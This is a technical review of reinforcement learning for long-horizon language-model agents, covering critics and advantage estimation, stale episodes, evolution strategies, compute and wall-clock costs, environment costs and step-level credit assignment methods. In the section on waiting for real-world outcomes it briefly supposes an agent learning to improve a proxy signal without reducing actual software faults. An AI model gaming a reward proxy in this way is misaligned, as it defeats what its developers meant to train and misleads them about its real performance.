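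How much a critic helps depends on how training computes the advantage from its predictions. In the task with one decisive choice, a perfect critic predicts 0.5 before the choice and 0 or 1 after it. If the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at each step, steps after the choice get zero, but steps before it still get +½ or −½ at random. If the advantage is instead the change in the prediction from one step to the next, only the decisive choice has a nonzero advantage. This removes the noise from the other steps, so the gradient no longer gets noisier as the episode lengthens.

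Bootstrapping uses the critic's later predictions in place of the final reward, which introduces bias when the critic is wrong. If the critic still predicts 0.5 after the decisive choice and until the tests run, the last step gets all the credit and the decisive one gets none. More episodes can't correct this, because the average update is itself biased.

Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced, blends the two approaches. For a reward r_t and a critic's prediction V, it computes

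δ_t = r_t + γV(c_{t+1}) − V(c_t)

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With γ at 1, the advantage estimate is just the next change in the critic's prediction when λ is 0, and the full final reward minus the current prediction when λ is 1. Lowering λ reduces variance, but actions then get direct credit over fewer later steps, and the estimate relies more on the critic.

The discount factor γ reduces a reward's value with each step of delay. At γ = 0.999, a reward loses half its value in about 690 steps. Discounting reduces variance by shrinking the influence of distant rewards, but it also changes the goal of training, so it biases the update even if the critic is perfect. An agent trained with a strong discount has little reason to accept a small loss now for a large gain much later. The critic can't restore the influence of distant rewards, because it learns to predict discounted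 rewards.

For language models, Wei and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to 1 − 1/(αT), where T is the episode length. The final reward then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, however long the episode is. This weight is 0.51 when α is 1.5 and under 0.0001 when α is 0.1.

In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to complete tasks by typing commands, in episodes of up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. With 128 or 512 episodes per update, PPO scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher than GRPO on two test sets. With 2,048 episodes, the methods tied. PPO with 128 episodes per update roughly matched GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. PPO's figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours to prepare the critic, but its total would still be lower than GRPO's. Each setting had only one training run, and the critic could see the grading tests and the target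 state, which developers may not have for every task.

In the control tasks, GRPO needed more episodes per update to catch up when episodes were longer. In Pendulum with α at 0.1, GRPO took the lead at 4 episodes per update when episodes had 5 actions, at 256 when they had 25, and only at 65,536 when they had 200. A critic is therefore most useful when episodes are long and developers can't run many of them.

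### Reusing episodes from an older policy

The policy gradient assumes that the current policy produced the episodes. In practice an older version often did, because developers may update the weights while long episodes are still running. The exact correction for this staleness weights each episode by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it. That weight is a product of T ratios, one for each token:

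ρ_t = π_new(y_t | c_t) / π_old(y_t | c_t)

The product averages 1 over episodes from the old policy, but its variance grows exponentially with length. If the ratios vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the variance of the product over an episode of T tokens is 1.0004^T − 1. That is about 0.5 for 1,000 tokens and about 10^15 for the 86,000 tokens in the software repair. A typical repair would get a weight of about 1 in 30 million. The average would still be 1 because of extremely rare episodes with enormous weights, which a real batch would almost never contain.

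Developers usually avoid multiplying the ratios together by correcting each token with its own ratio and limiting how far that ratio can affect the update. Wei and colleagues ignored tokens with ratios outside the range 0.5 to 5, and in the command-line tasks they allowed the model to be at most four updates ahead of the version that produced the episode. Correcting each token separately introduces some bias because it ignores how the new policy would have changed the contexts the agent reached. The bias is small if the two policies are similar, so the method works best with recent episodes.

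### Is length itself the obstacle?

A theorem suggests that length alone need not make learning much harder. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) considered tasks with a fixed list of states and actions and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. They proved that the number of episodes required to find a nearly optimal policy need grow only with powers of the logarithm of length. Other researchers had conjectured that it must grow at least in proportion to length.

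One method builds a large but finite set of candidate policies that is certain to contain a good one. It records what happened each time the agent took a given action in a given state, then reuses those records to simulate episodes for other candidates. Longer episodes increase the number of candidates, but the number of episodes needed depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The method works because states recur, so one visit provides information about later ones. A language model's state is its whole context, which almost never recurs exactly. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^430,000 possible texts of 86,000 tokens. The theorem's bound grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, so the bound is useless here unless the learner can treat many contexts as equivalent. The bound also covers only the number of episodes, and each episode still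 takes more compute as it gets longer. The theorem shows that longer tasks don't always need many more episodes, but it doesn't provide a practical way to train a language model.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) found that task length was a serious obstacle for common methods of offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed store of recorded behaviour. The study tested four standard methods on four hard tasks with simulated robots, including moving eight cubes and solving a puzzle by pressing buttons, with up to a billion recorded steps per task. No method solved all four tasks, and all scored zero on the eight cubes. A model with 591 million parameters, 35 times larger than the original, did better on some tasks but did not master them. The same methods generally did well with fewer cubes or buttons.

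To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues used a simulated combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states. At each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered every state and action evenly, so the agent didn't have to discover the right combination by luck. One method learned each state's value from its prediction for the next state, and another from its prediction for the state 64 steps ahead. The one-step method's success rate fell faster as the lock grew. Both methods fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step method's values were much further from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. In a lock with 4,096 states, an error can pass through 4,095 predictions with the one-step method and about 64 with the 64-step method.

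On the robot tasks, they then looked 25 or 50 steps ahead instead of one. They also tested SHARSA, a method that additionally splits the policy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that reaches them. The table shows success rates with a billion recorded steps.

| Task | One step ahead | 25 or 50 steps ahead | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 96% |
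| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 71% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The tasks stayed the same length, so much of the difficulty came from the number of predictions and decisions that the methods chained together. The task with eight cubes remained hard even for SHARSA, whose success rate was higher with 100 million recorded steps (36 per cent) than with a billion. The bias that Park and colleagues found accumulates through a critic, which makes it a different obstacle from noise in the policy gradient. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids that bias but has more variance.

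OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned from games of about 45 minutes with roughly 20,000 actions each. During a training run in 2018, OpenAI raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997, so that a reward lost half its value over five minutes instead of 46 seconds. Even then, at the start of a 45-minute game, a win counted for only about 0.2 per cent of its full value. The agents also received rewards during the game, such as for gaining gold, and a critic helped assign credit to earlier actions. OpenAI reduced the noise by using very large batches of about 2 million game frames. Training on episodes of 20,000 actions was therefore possible years ago, but it relied on frequent rewards and a simulator that could run thousands of games at once.

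### Changing the weights instead of the actions

Evolution strategies avoid the sum over tokens altogether. In each trial, the developer adds a small random change to the model's weights, runs the changed model and records its reward. The update then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. If ε is the random change and σ its size, one trial gives the estimate

ĝ = (A/σ) · ε

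Evolution strategies make one random draw per trial instead of one per token. Salimans and colleagues argued in 2017 that the variance of the gradient estimate therefore doesn't depend on the episode length T, which would make the method attractive when actions have long-lasting effects and good critics are hard to train. In the task with one decisive choice, the compute required would grow with T instead of T².

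This holds only if the size of the random change and the spread of rewards stay the same. Each change affects every token, so a change that is harmless over 100 steps might ruin an attempt over 10,000. A developer would then have to use smaller changes, which would increase the variance. The variance also grows with the number of weights, which is why many researchers expected the method to fail on large models. But if only a few directions matter for a task, as the experiment with 13 trained numbers suggests, most of that noise may do little harm.

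Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to train all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. They report that the method outperformed established reinforcement-learning methods in several respects, including tolerance of long tasks and delayed rewards. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) extends the tests to long reasoning tasks, tool use and web browsing, and reports that evolution strategies become preferable to reinforcement learning on long agentic reasoning tasks. It attributes the advantage partly to not dividing the reward between turns. That can't explain an advantage over GRPO, which doesn't divide the reward either, so lower noise is a more plausible explanation. The comparisons may also depend on how many episodes each method used per update, since changing that number alone changed whether PPO or GRPO did better in Wei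 and colleagues' experiments.

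## What a long episode costs in computing and time

Training needs more episodes when gradients are noisier, and each episode takes more computing and time as it gets longer. The computing for one update is roughly the number of episodes in it, times the tokens per episode, times the computing per token. The time for one update depends on how fast the model writes, how long the agent waits for its tools, and when the last episode finishes.

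### A worked example

Developers measure computing in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for that token, which in many large models are only a small share of the total. Training on the token afterwards takes about 6 more FLOP per active parameter, 2 to run the model over it again and 4 to compute the gradient.

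The figures in the table below are calculated from assumptions rather than measured. The assumed run has 1,000 updates, each using 128 tasks with 8 attempts at each task, and trains a model with 40 billion active parameters, like the open model GLM-5.2. This gives about a million episodes, and each token takes 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP. The times are based on an agent that writes 100 tokens a second and never waits for a tool, and on updates that don't overlap.

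| Tokens per episode | Computing for 1,000 updates | Time for one episode | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 1 million | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| 100 million | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.6 days | 32 years |

Computing grows in proportion to episode length here because the number of episodes stays fixed. If the number of episodes needed also grows in proportion to their length, as in the task with one decisive choice, computing grows with the square of the length.

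Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in training environments, estimates in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that such runs cost $480 per task. It assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts per task and $15 per million tokens. At the same price per token, the three runs in the table would cost about $460,000, $15 million and $1.5 billion. A developer that owns its chips probably pays less.

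### Time can run out before computing does

A large developer could supply the computing for the longest run in the table. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) estimates that pre-training for models from the time of OpenAI's o3 used about 10^25 FLOP, a third as much as that run. He also notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and that a chart from the launch suggested it had used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If each GPU did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak for Nvidia's H100, the cluster would complete 3 × 10^25 FLOP in about five days and 6 × 10^26 in three months.

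The 1,000 updates would still take 32 years, because each one needs episodes from the current model and an episode lasts 11.6 days. More GPUs allow more episodes to run side by side but do little to speed up a single one. Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Laminar* that spreading one model over more GPUs only slightly reduced the time per token. Even with million-token episodes, where the computing is about 3 per cent of 10^25 FLOP, the updates would take nearly four months.

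Developers can shorten training by generating tokens faster or making fewer updates. Generating 1,000 tokens a second cuts 32 years to 3.2, and also making 100 updates instead of 1,000 cuts it to about four months. But each update then has to achieve more. Larger batches help with this as long as noise in the gradient limits progress. Once the gradient is accurate, more episodes from the same policy add little, and further progress requires new episodes from the improved policy.

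### Why writing one token at a time is slow

A GPU can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. To generate one token, it has to read every active weight. For 40 billion weights of two bytes each, that is 80 gigabytes, which takes about 24 milliseconds to read at an H100's memory speed. The arithmetic for the token takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. Splitting the model over several GPUs shortens both times but keeps their ratio about the same. In training, the GPUs can process all the tokens of a finished episode together, so they read the weights once for thousands of tokens.

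Developers make generation more efficient by running many episodes at once, so the GPU can use each reading of the weights for all of them. Sheng and colleagues report that generating the next token for fewer than 8 episodes takes nearly as long as for 64. Running episodes together helps less when contexts are long, because each episode needs its own KV cache, which stores numbers for every earlier token so that the GPU doesn't have to recompute the history at each new one. In a model with 46 layers that stores 8 keys and 8 values per layer, each made of 128 two-byte numbers, the cache grows by about 0.19 megabytes per token. It reaches 15 gigabytes at 80,000 tokens and 188 gigabytes at a million. The caches for five 80,000-token episodes would nearly fill an 80-gigabyte GPU, even without the model's weights.

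The worked example leaves out the computing for attention, the part of the model that compares each new token with earlier ones. Each comparison with an earlier token takes about 4 FLOP × layers × heads × numbers per head, where heads are the comparisons that each layer makes in parallel. The open model GLM-4.5-Air has 46 layers, 96 heads per layer and 12 billion active parameters. If each head uses 128 numbers, attention takes as much computing as the rest of the model once the context reaches about 10,600 tokens, and 7.5 times as much at 80,000. Without a limit on the context, the total computing for attention grows with the square of episode length. Compaction prevents this by capping the context, and some newer designs compare each token with only part of the history.

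Designers have also been shrinking the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses a much smaller cache than the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro and performs similarly on many tests. But it scored 45.2 on a test with long documents, compared with 51.5 for the larger model, so the smaller cache may hurt performance on long contexts, where the saving matters most.

Generation needs a quarter of the FLOP in the worked example but takes most of the time in real training. *RollPacker* (2025) measured updates of the same size, 128 tasks with 8 attempts each, on a 14-billion-parameter model writing up to 16,000 tokens. Generation took about 70 per cent of the time, training 21 to 23 per cent, and scoring the rest. The GPUs therefore did arithmetic roughly a tenth as fast during generation as during training.

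FLOP counts can greatly underestimate how long it takes to train an agent. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used 64 GPUs to train GLM-4.5-Air to repair software. The run made 100 updates in 23 hours, using 11,092 episodes in which the model wrote about 40,000 tokens each. At 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token written, this needs 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which the GPUs could do in 11 minutes at peak speed. That figure omits attention, the critic, and the text that the agent read. Even if including these raised the total thirtyfold, the computation would take less than six of the 23 hours at peak speed.

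### Waiting for the slowest episode

In synchronous training, every episode in the batch must finish before the update. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Heddle*, write the time for the batch as

time = max_i (Q_i + N_i · s · α_i + E_i)

For episode i, Q is the time spent in a queue, N the number of tokens, s the time per token on an otherwise empty GPU, α the slowdown from sharing that GPU, and E the time spent on tools. The formula takes the maximum over episodes, so one slow episode delays the whole update. In the reported coding runs, the slowest episode took more than four times as long as the median. With 1,024 episodes per update, a delay that affects one episode in a thousand would hold up about 64 per cent of updates.

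The slowest episodes also leave most GPUs idle. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a setting with 256 episodes on 16 GPUs in which the last few episodes took 30 to 80 per cent of the generation time. Adding GPUs doesn't solve this, because the remaining episodes can't use them efficiently.

Some systems reduce the waiting while still training only on episodes from the current model. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) found that idle GPUs and small batches wasted 17 to 40 per cent of GPU time across two tasks and several types of hardware. Their system moves unfinished episodes onto fewer GPUs and uses the rest to compute gradients from finished ones, which made training up to 1.36 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues instead use a small model to predict which episodes will be long, then give those priority and more GPUs. They report up to 2.5 times as many episodes per unit of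 time. In both systems, the weights still can't be updated until the longest episode is done.

Asynchronous training updates the model without waiting for every episode to finish. Some GPUs generate episodes continuously while others update the model with the finished ones. Sheng and colleagues let each episode run to its end at its own pace, using the version of the model that started it, and report up to 5.48 times the throughput of earlier systems on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Throughput measures how much data the system processes, so the model doesn't necessarily learn 5.48 times as fast.

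Another approach, the partial rollout, pauses unfinished episodes whenever new weights arrive and continues them with the updated model, so the later part of a long episode comes from newer weights. But the GPUs must rebuild the KV cache after each update, because the old one was computed with different weights. A single episode also mixes the behaviour of several versions of the model, which Sheng and colleagues found slowed learning.

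GRPO adds another wait because it can't compute an advantage until every attempt in the group has finished. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use one attempt per task and a critic in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. The time saved depends on the setting. In the *CompactionRL* experiments, a similar method took 23 hours and a group-based one took 25 hours for about the same number of episodes.

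### The price of staleness

An asynchronous system trains on episodes from older versions of the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measures an episode's staleness as the average number of updates between the version that generated each token and the version trained on it. The paper separates updates that happen during the episode from those that happen while the finished episode waits in a pool. A better system can shorten the wait, but the number of updates during the episode grows with its length. If the model updates every ten minutes and one version generates an entire 2.8-hour episode, that version is about 17 updates behind when the episode ends.

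Li, Ling and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and varied how many updates old an episode could be. Early learning was slower when they allowed older episodes, and slowest at their limit of eight updates. They then kept the pool small by discarding surplus episodes that had waited longest or whose text the current model would be less likely to write. This matched synchronous training with 47.1 per cent less GPU time. Asynchronous training can therefore save a lot of GPU time even after accounting for slower learning, at least on mathematics problems that take one response.

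Discarding episodes purely by age would be riskier for long tasks. Long episodes go stale soonest and often come from hard problems, so the model would train mostly on short, easy ones. Discarding long episodes would also waste the computing already used to generate them, as *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) points out. The report describes the same bias toward short episodes at the start of a run, when they finish first. Its remedy is to generate several batches before the first update, so that long episodes have time to finish.

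Staleness can also make training fail. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied S, the number of updates between transfers of new weights to the GPUs that write episodes. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and its largest stable value fell roughly in proportion to 1/S. Doubling the number of updates between transfers therefore requires making each about half as large, so the weights move about the same total distance between transfers. If this held generally, asynchronous training would keep GPUs busy without letting the model learn much faster than new episodes could arrive, and most of the 32 years would remain.

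Song and colleagues used plain GRPO without correcting for staleness, mostly on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and corrections clearly help. Hou and colleagues report that standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates in their asynchronous runs. Their single-attempt method, which ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much since the model wrote them, stayed stable for about 1,000 updates, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. GRPO with the same correction was also stable, so the correction prevented the collapse. On software repair, corrected GRPO scored 27.0 per cent, compared with 29.8 for the single-attempt method and 23.0 before training.

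Evolution strategies might tolerate delay better. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes that claim, but it tested only one model in one environment, with one run per condition and artificial delays. No method of handling staleness shortens the wait to see a new policy's results. If episodes last 11.6 days, a developer can observe at most about 31 successive generations of complete episodes in a year, however many updates happen in between.

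### The cost of environments

A software agent needs its own isolated copy of the code and tools for every attempt, usually in a container, a lightweight substitute for a separate computer. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) explains that training runs so many attempts at once that it puts heavy pressure on the systems running the containers. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) found that preparing containers added substantial delay even when done fully in parallel. Developers can start containers early, but *Sandman* (2026), which describes Amazon's system, notes that this reserves machines before any agent needs them.

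A good system adds little overhead to each command. *Sandman* measured a median of 2 milliseconds for a command that does nothing, compared with 204 milliseconds for the slowest alternative. Over the 200 calls in the software repair, these delays total 0.4 and 41 seconds. *Orchard* (2026) used a different test and found averages of 0.28 to 2.05 seconds across four services, which would add between one and seven minutes to the 77-minute repair. Slow builds and tests take far longer, and a faster container service can't remove that time.

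For software tasks, running the containers probably costs less than generating the tokens. A million repairs of 77 minutes each would take about 1.3 million container-hours. At an assumed ten cents an hour, that is $130,000, about a tenth of the price of the written tokens at Mechanize's rate. Designing good tasks can cost much more. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year.

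Longer episodes also give the environment more time to fail. If a container has a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing each hour, it will crash in about 0.13 per cent of 77-minute episodes but in 24 per cent of 11.6-day ones. An agent that was working well may then get a reward of 0, which adds noise to the gradient. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes filtering out such failures, but the work done before the crash is still lost unless the system has saved the state of the environment.

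A simulator can reduce the clock time a long task takes, but at five to ten hours per run, as in the first Vending-Bench, 1,000 updates in sequence would still take 7 to 14 months. Grading adds to the delay. In the *RollPacker* measurements, grading took 5 to 13 per cent of the time for each update, on tasks where a program or another model could judge a short answer. Grading would take longer if it required reading a million-token record or running a large test suite, and longer still if a human expert had to do it.

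Faster chips can't shorten the wait for some outcomes. Suppose the reward depends on how many faults users report in the month after a software release. A developer could release 100,000 different patches at once and get a precise gradient, but could see how the updated agent performs only 12 times a year, so 1,000 updates in sequence would take about 83 years. To update more often, the developer would need an earlier signal that predicts the number of faults, and the agent might learn to improve that signal without reducing faults.

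### How much more computing buys

Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning suggests another economic limit, because improving a reasoning model through more training takes a much larger increase in computing than letting it write more when it answers. In charts that OpenAI published with o1, about 100 times as much computing at the time of use raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in training computing raised it only from about 33 to 66. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times as much training computing. A later OpenAI chart roughly fits this estimate, with accuracy on another version of the competition rising from 26 to 88 per cent as training computing increased 10,000-fold.

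Such increases were affordable because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the total training cost. If it starts at 1 per cent of the pre-training cost, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9 per cent. Once it costs as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected that scaling reinforcement learning would soon stop producing cheap gains.

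He has also suggested, with some doubt, that growing episodes could explain part of the poor return. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, computing grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computing allows only 10 times the steps. If performance also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope of performance against the logarithm of computing. If length grows as the k-th power of the number of steps, the slope falls by a factor of k + 1. Keeping episodes short avoids that loss, which is a reason to expect developers to use short episodes wherever they teach the necessary skills.

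Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that letting a model write more is often the cheaper way to solve tasks it can already manage, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The figure rests on a few points read from charts with no numbers on the computing axis, and reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. Epoch AI cites a study of smaller runs in which a better method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. The paper version of Ord's argument, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), includes a copy of the o1 chart that marks relative computing and confirms the 100-fold range. This resolves the objection about missing numbers, but there are still few data points, and they come from competition mathematics, where episodes are much shorter than in long agent tasks.

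The cost of a given level of ability is also falling, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, Epoch AI estimates. Reaching about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. Shorter solutions also reduce the computing and time needed for each training episode, though a developer may use the savings to train on harder tasks that need long episodes again.

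### Cotra's effective horizon length

The argument that long tasks make training require more computing predates today's agents. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used it in a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy to forecast when AI might transform the economy. Her "effective horizon length" is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model makes it better or worse. The total computing for training is roughly the computing per second of experience, times the effective horizon length, times the number of samples, which grows with the size of the model.

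Cotra considered short horizons of up to about 17 minutes, medium ones of up to 12 days, and long ones of up to 32 years. Each range typically required a thousand times as much computing as the one before. The effective horizon can be shorter than the task if an agent uses one skill at every step, or far longer than one episode if the result depends on a rare decisive choice.

The long-horizon version now looks too pessimistic as a forecast of total training compute for tasks like software repair. Developers use long episodes only to improve a pre-trained model that already succeeds fairly often. In *CompactionRL*, GLM-4.5-Air's score on a software-repair test rose from 59.8 to 66.4 per cent after 100 updates, and nobody had to multiply the compute used in pre-training by the length of a repair. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because training with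 short horizons had come to seem more plausible.

The formula may still apply to skills that pre-training doesn't teach and that only a distant outcome can reveal, but it probably understates the difficulty of learning them because it counts computing and not calendar time. More chips can provide a thousand times as much computing, but a thousand month-long trials run in sequence still take 83 years.

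## Methods for assigning credit and for training past the context window

Even when developers can't shorten long episodes, a better training method can help the model learn more from each one. Researchers have mostly tried to do this by giving each action its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. They have also trained agents to summarise their own history when the context window is full and continue the episode from the summary.

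### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), assigns credit to individual steps using the same group of attempts as GRPO. As *State2State* (2026) summarises the procedure, once the attempts at a task are complete, the algorithm searches them for "anchor states", which are states that occur more than once. It groups the actions the agent took from each anchor state and compares the results that followed. This requires no extra attempts, whereas restarting the agent many times from every state would multiply the computation needed for training.

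One of the usual tests is ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at putting a clean mug in a coffee machine, and four of them pass through the same state, with the agent in front of a closed cupboard. One of the four succeeds 5 steps later, another succeeds 15 steps later, and two fail. GiGPO discounts the final reward by the number of steps remaining. At 0.95 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.77 in the faster success and 0.46 in the slower one. Subtracting the mean of the four values and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.42, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94 for the four actions taken at the cupboard. GiGPO adds this step-level advantage to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt:

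A_t = A_episode + ω · A_step,t

Here ω is the weight of the step-level part. A good action in a failed attempt can now receive less of the blame for the failure, or none.

The comparison removes noise from everything that happened before the shared state. If one attempt wasted its first ten steps in the wrong room, those steps don't lower the credit given to its action at the cupboard. Later steps still add noise, so the gradient gets noisier as episodes get longer.

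GiGPO also needs states to recur. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GiGPO matches steps by the agent's current observation, so it can group steps with different histories. For example, two agents may face the same cupboard when only one has washed the mug. In the software repair, all attempts start from the same code, but after a few dozen edits hardly any two working copies would be identical. Matching on something looser, such as the output of the last command, would group attempts whose code differs.

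### Judging actions in hindsight

Another approach waits until the result is known and then considers how much each action had to do with it. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed this in 2019, using the ratio

ρ = P(action | state, success) / P(action | state)

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance of success before it. An action that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.6 has a ratio of 2. If an action appears equally often in successful attempts and other attempts, its ratio is 1 and it deserves no special credit.

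The difficulty is estimating the top half of the ratio. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own model for this. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

1. The agent completes a group of attempts, and each gets a GRPO advantage as usual.
2. The system adds the successful final state to the model's prompt and runs the model over the actions again. The model writes nothing new. It only gives a probability to each token already there, which takes about 8 per cent of training time.
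3. The system averages the log-probabilities of an action's tokens, divides by 5 to reduce the differences, and converts the result back to a probability. Dividing by the average for the attempt gives an estimate of ρ, which the system limits to between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. It multiplies ρ by the discounted final reward, standardises the result within the group, and adds it to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts it sets negative values of this extra term to zero, so no action loses credit for a low hindsight score.

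The experiments used ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. The models were the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs. The figures for GRPO and GiGPO come from the GiGPO paper.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
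|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |

Both methods clearly beat GRPO, but the table doesn't show which is better. The GiGPO paper also reports a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation. This variant reached 67.4 and 75.2 per cent on WebShop, so it did better than HCAPO with the larger model.

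It is also unclear how much of HCAPO's gain comes from hindsight. HCAPO estimates ρ by dividing an action's score by the attempt's average score, whereas the original ratio divides by the probability of the same action without hindsight. An obvious action, such as opening the only door, can therefore score above average even though knowing the result made it no more likely. The scores also vary little. If an action's typical token has a probability of 0.9 in hindsight, its score is only about 12 per cent higher than that of an action whose typical token has a probability of 0.5. By comparison, finishing four steps sooner raises the discounted reward by 23 per cent at the 0.95 discount used in the experiments. HCAPO may work partly by favouring shorter attempts, and the average WebShop attempt did fall from about 7.8 steps under GRPO to 5.8. Raising the weight of the extra term from 0 to 1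 lifted the smaller model's ALFWorld score from 72.8 to 87.0 per cent, but a higher weight increases both the influence of the hindsight score and the preference for speed. A run with ρ fixed at 1 would separate the two effects.

Tan, Yang and colleagues found a systematic error in how the model scored past actions. It identified the action that completed a chore but sometimes gave low scores to the preparation, such as walking to the right place. Averaging each action's credit with that of the next one raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld score to 96.9 per cent. However, this averaging passes credit back only one step at a time, and in a long project the useful preparation may come hundreds of steps before the result.

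Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, estimate the ratio without asking a model for its judgement. They merge identical states from all the attempts into one graph, then work backwards from the successes and failures to estimate Φ, the chance of success from each state. If every action leads to a predictable next state, the ratio is just Φ after the action divided by Φ before it. They use the logarithm:

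credit = log Φ(next state) − log Φ(current state)

An action that raises Φ from 0.3 to 0.6 receives a credit of 0.69. Failed attempts also improve the estimates, because they pass through some of the same states. Zhu, Ren and colleagues report gains on ALFWorld of up to 24.6 points over GRPO and up to 4.7 over the best earlier step-level method. Since the credit is a change in the estimated chance of success, luck later in the attempt affects it only through errors in Φ. This avoids the noise that remains in GiGPO, as long as enough attempts visit each state to make Φ accurate.

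### When step-level credit rewards luck

A group of eight attempts rarely visits a state often enough for that. Suppose two attempts pass through the same state and take different actions, each of which leads to success half the time. There is a 50 per cent chance that one attempt succeeds and the other fails. Ignoring the discount, the successful attempt's action then gets a step-level advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, even though the actions are equally good. With four visits per action, the difference between their observed success rates still has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 200 visits per action.

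*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces ECPO, a method that treats each shared state as statistical evidence and weights it by its estimated reliability. When the evidence is weak, the weight is small and the update falls back on the advantage of the whole attempt. This keeps the agent from learning from chance results, but step-level credit also fades out wherever states rarely recur, as is normal in long, open-ended tasks.

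*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* (GACA) also suggests keeping both kinds of credit. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, whole-attempt credit alone scored 85.9 per cent, step-level credit alone 84.6, and the best fixed mixture 93.1. GACA gives step-level credit more weight where the agent's action was surprising to the model that wrote it, and it scored 96.9 per cent. Shuffling the same weights among the steps of each attempt cut the score to 88.5, so it mattered which steps got which weights. However, each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, and repeated runs might narrow the gaps.

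All this evidence comes from short tasks. Attempts end after at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. With at most 512 tokens per step, the agent can write no more than about 26,000 tokens in an ALFWorld attempt and 8,000 in a WebShop attempt, compared with 86,000 in the software repair. Both environments also have few enough states that different attempts often reach the same one.

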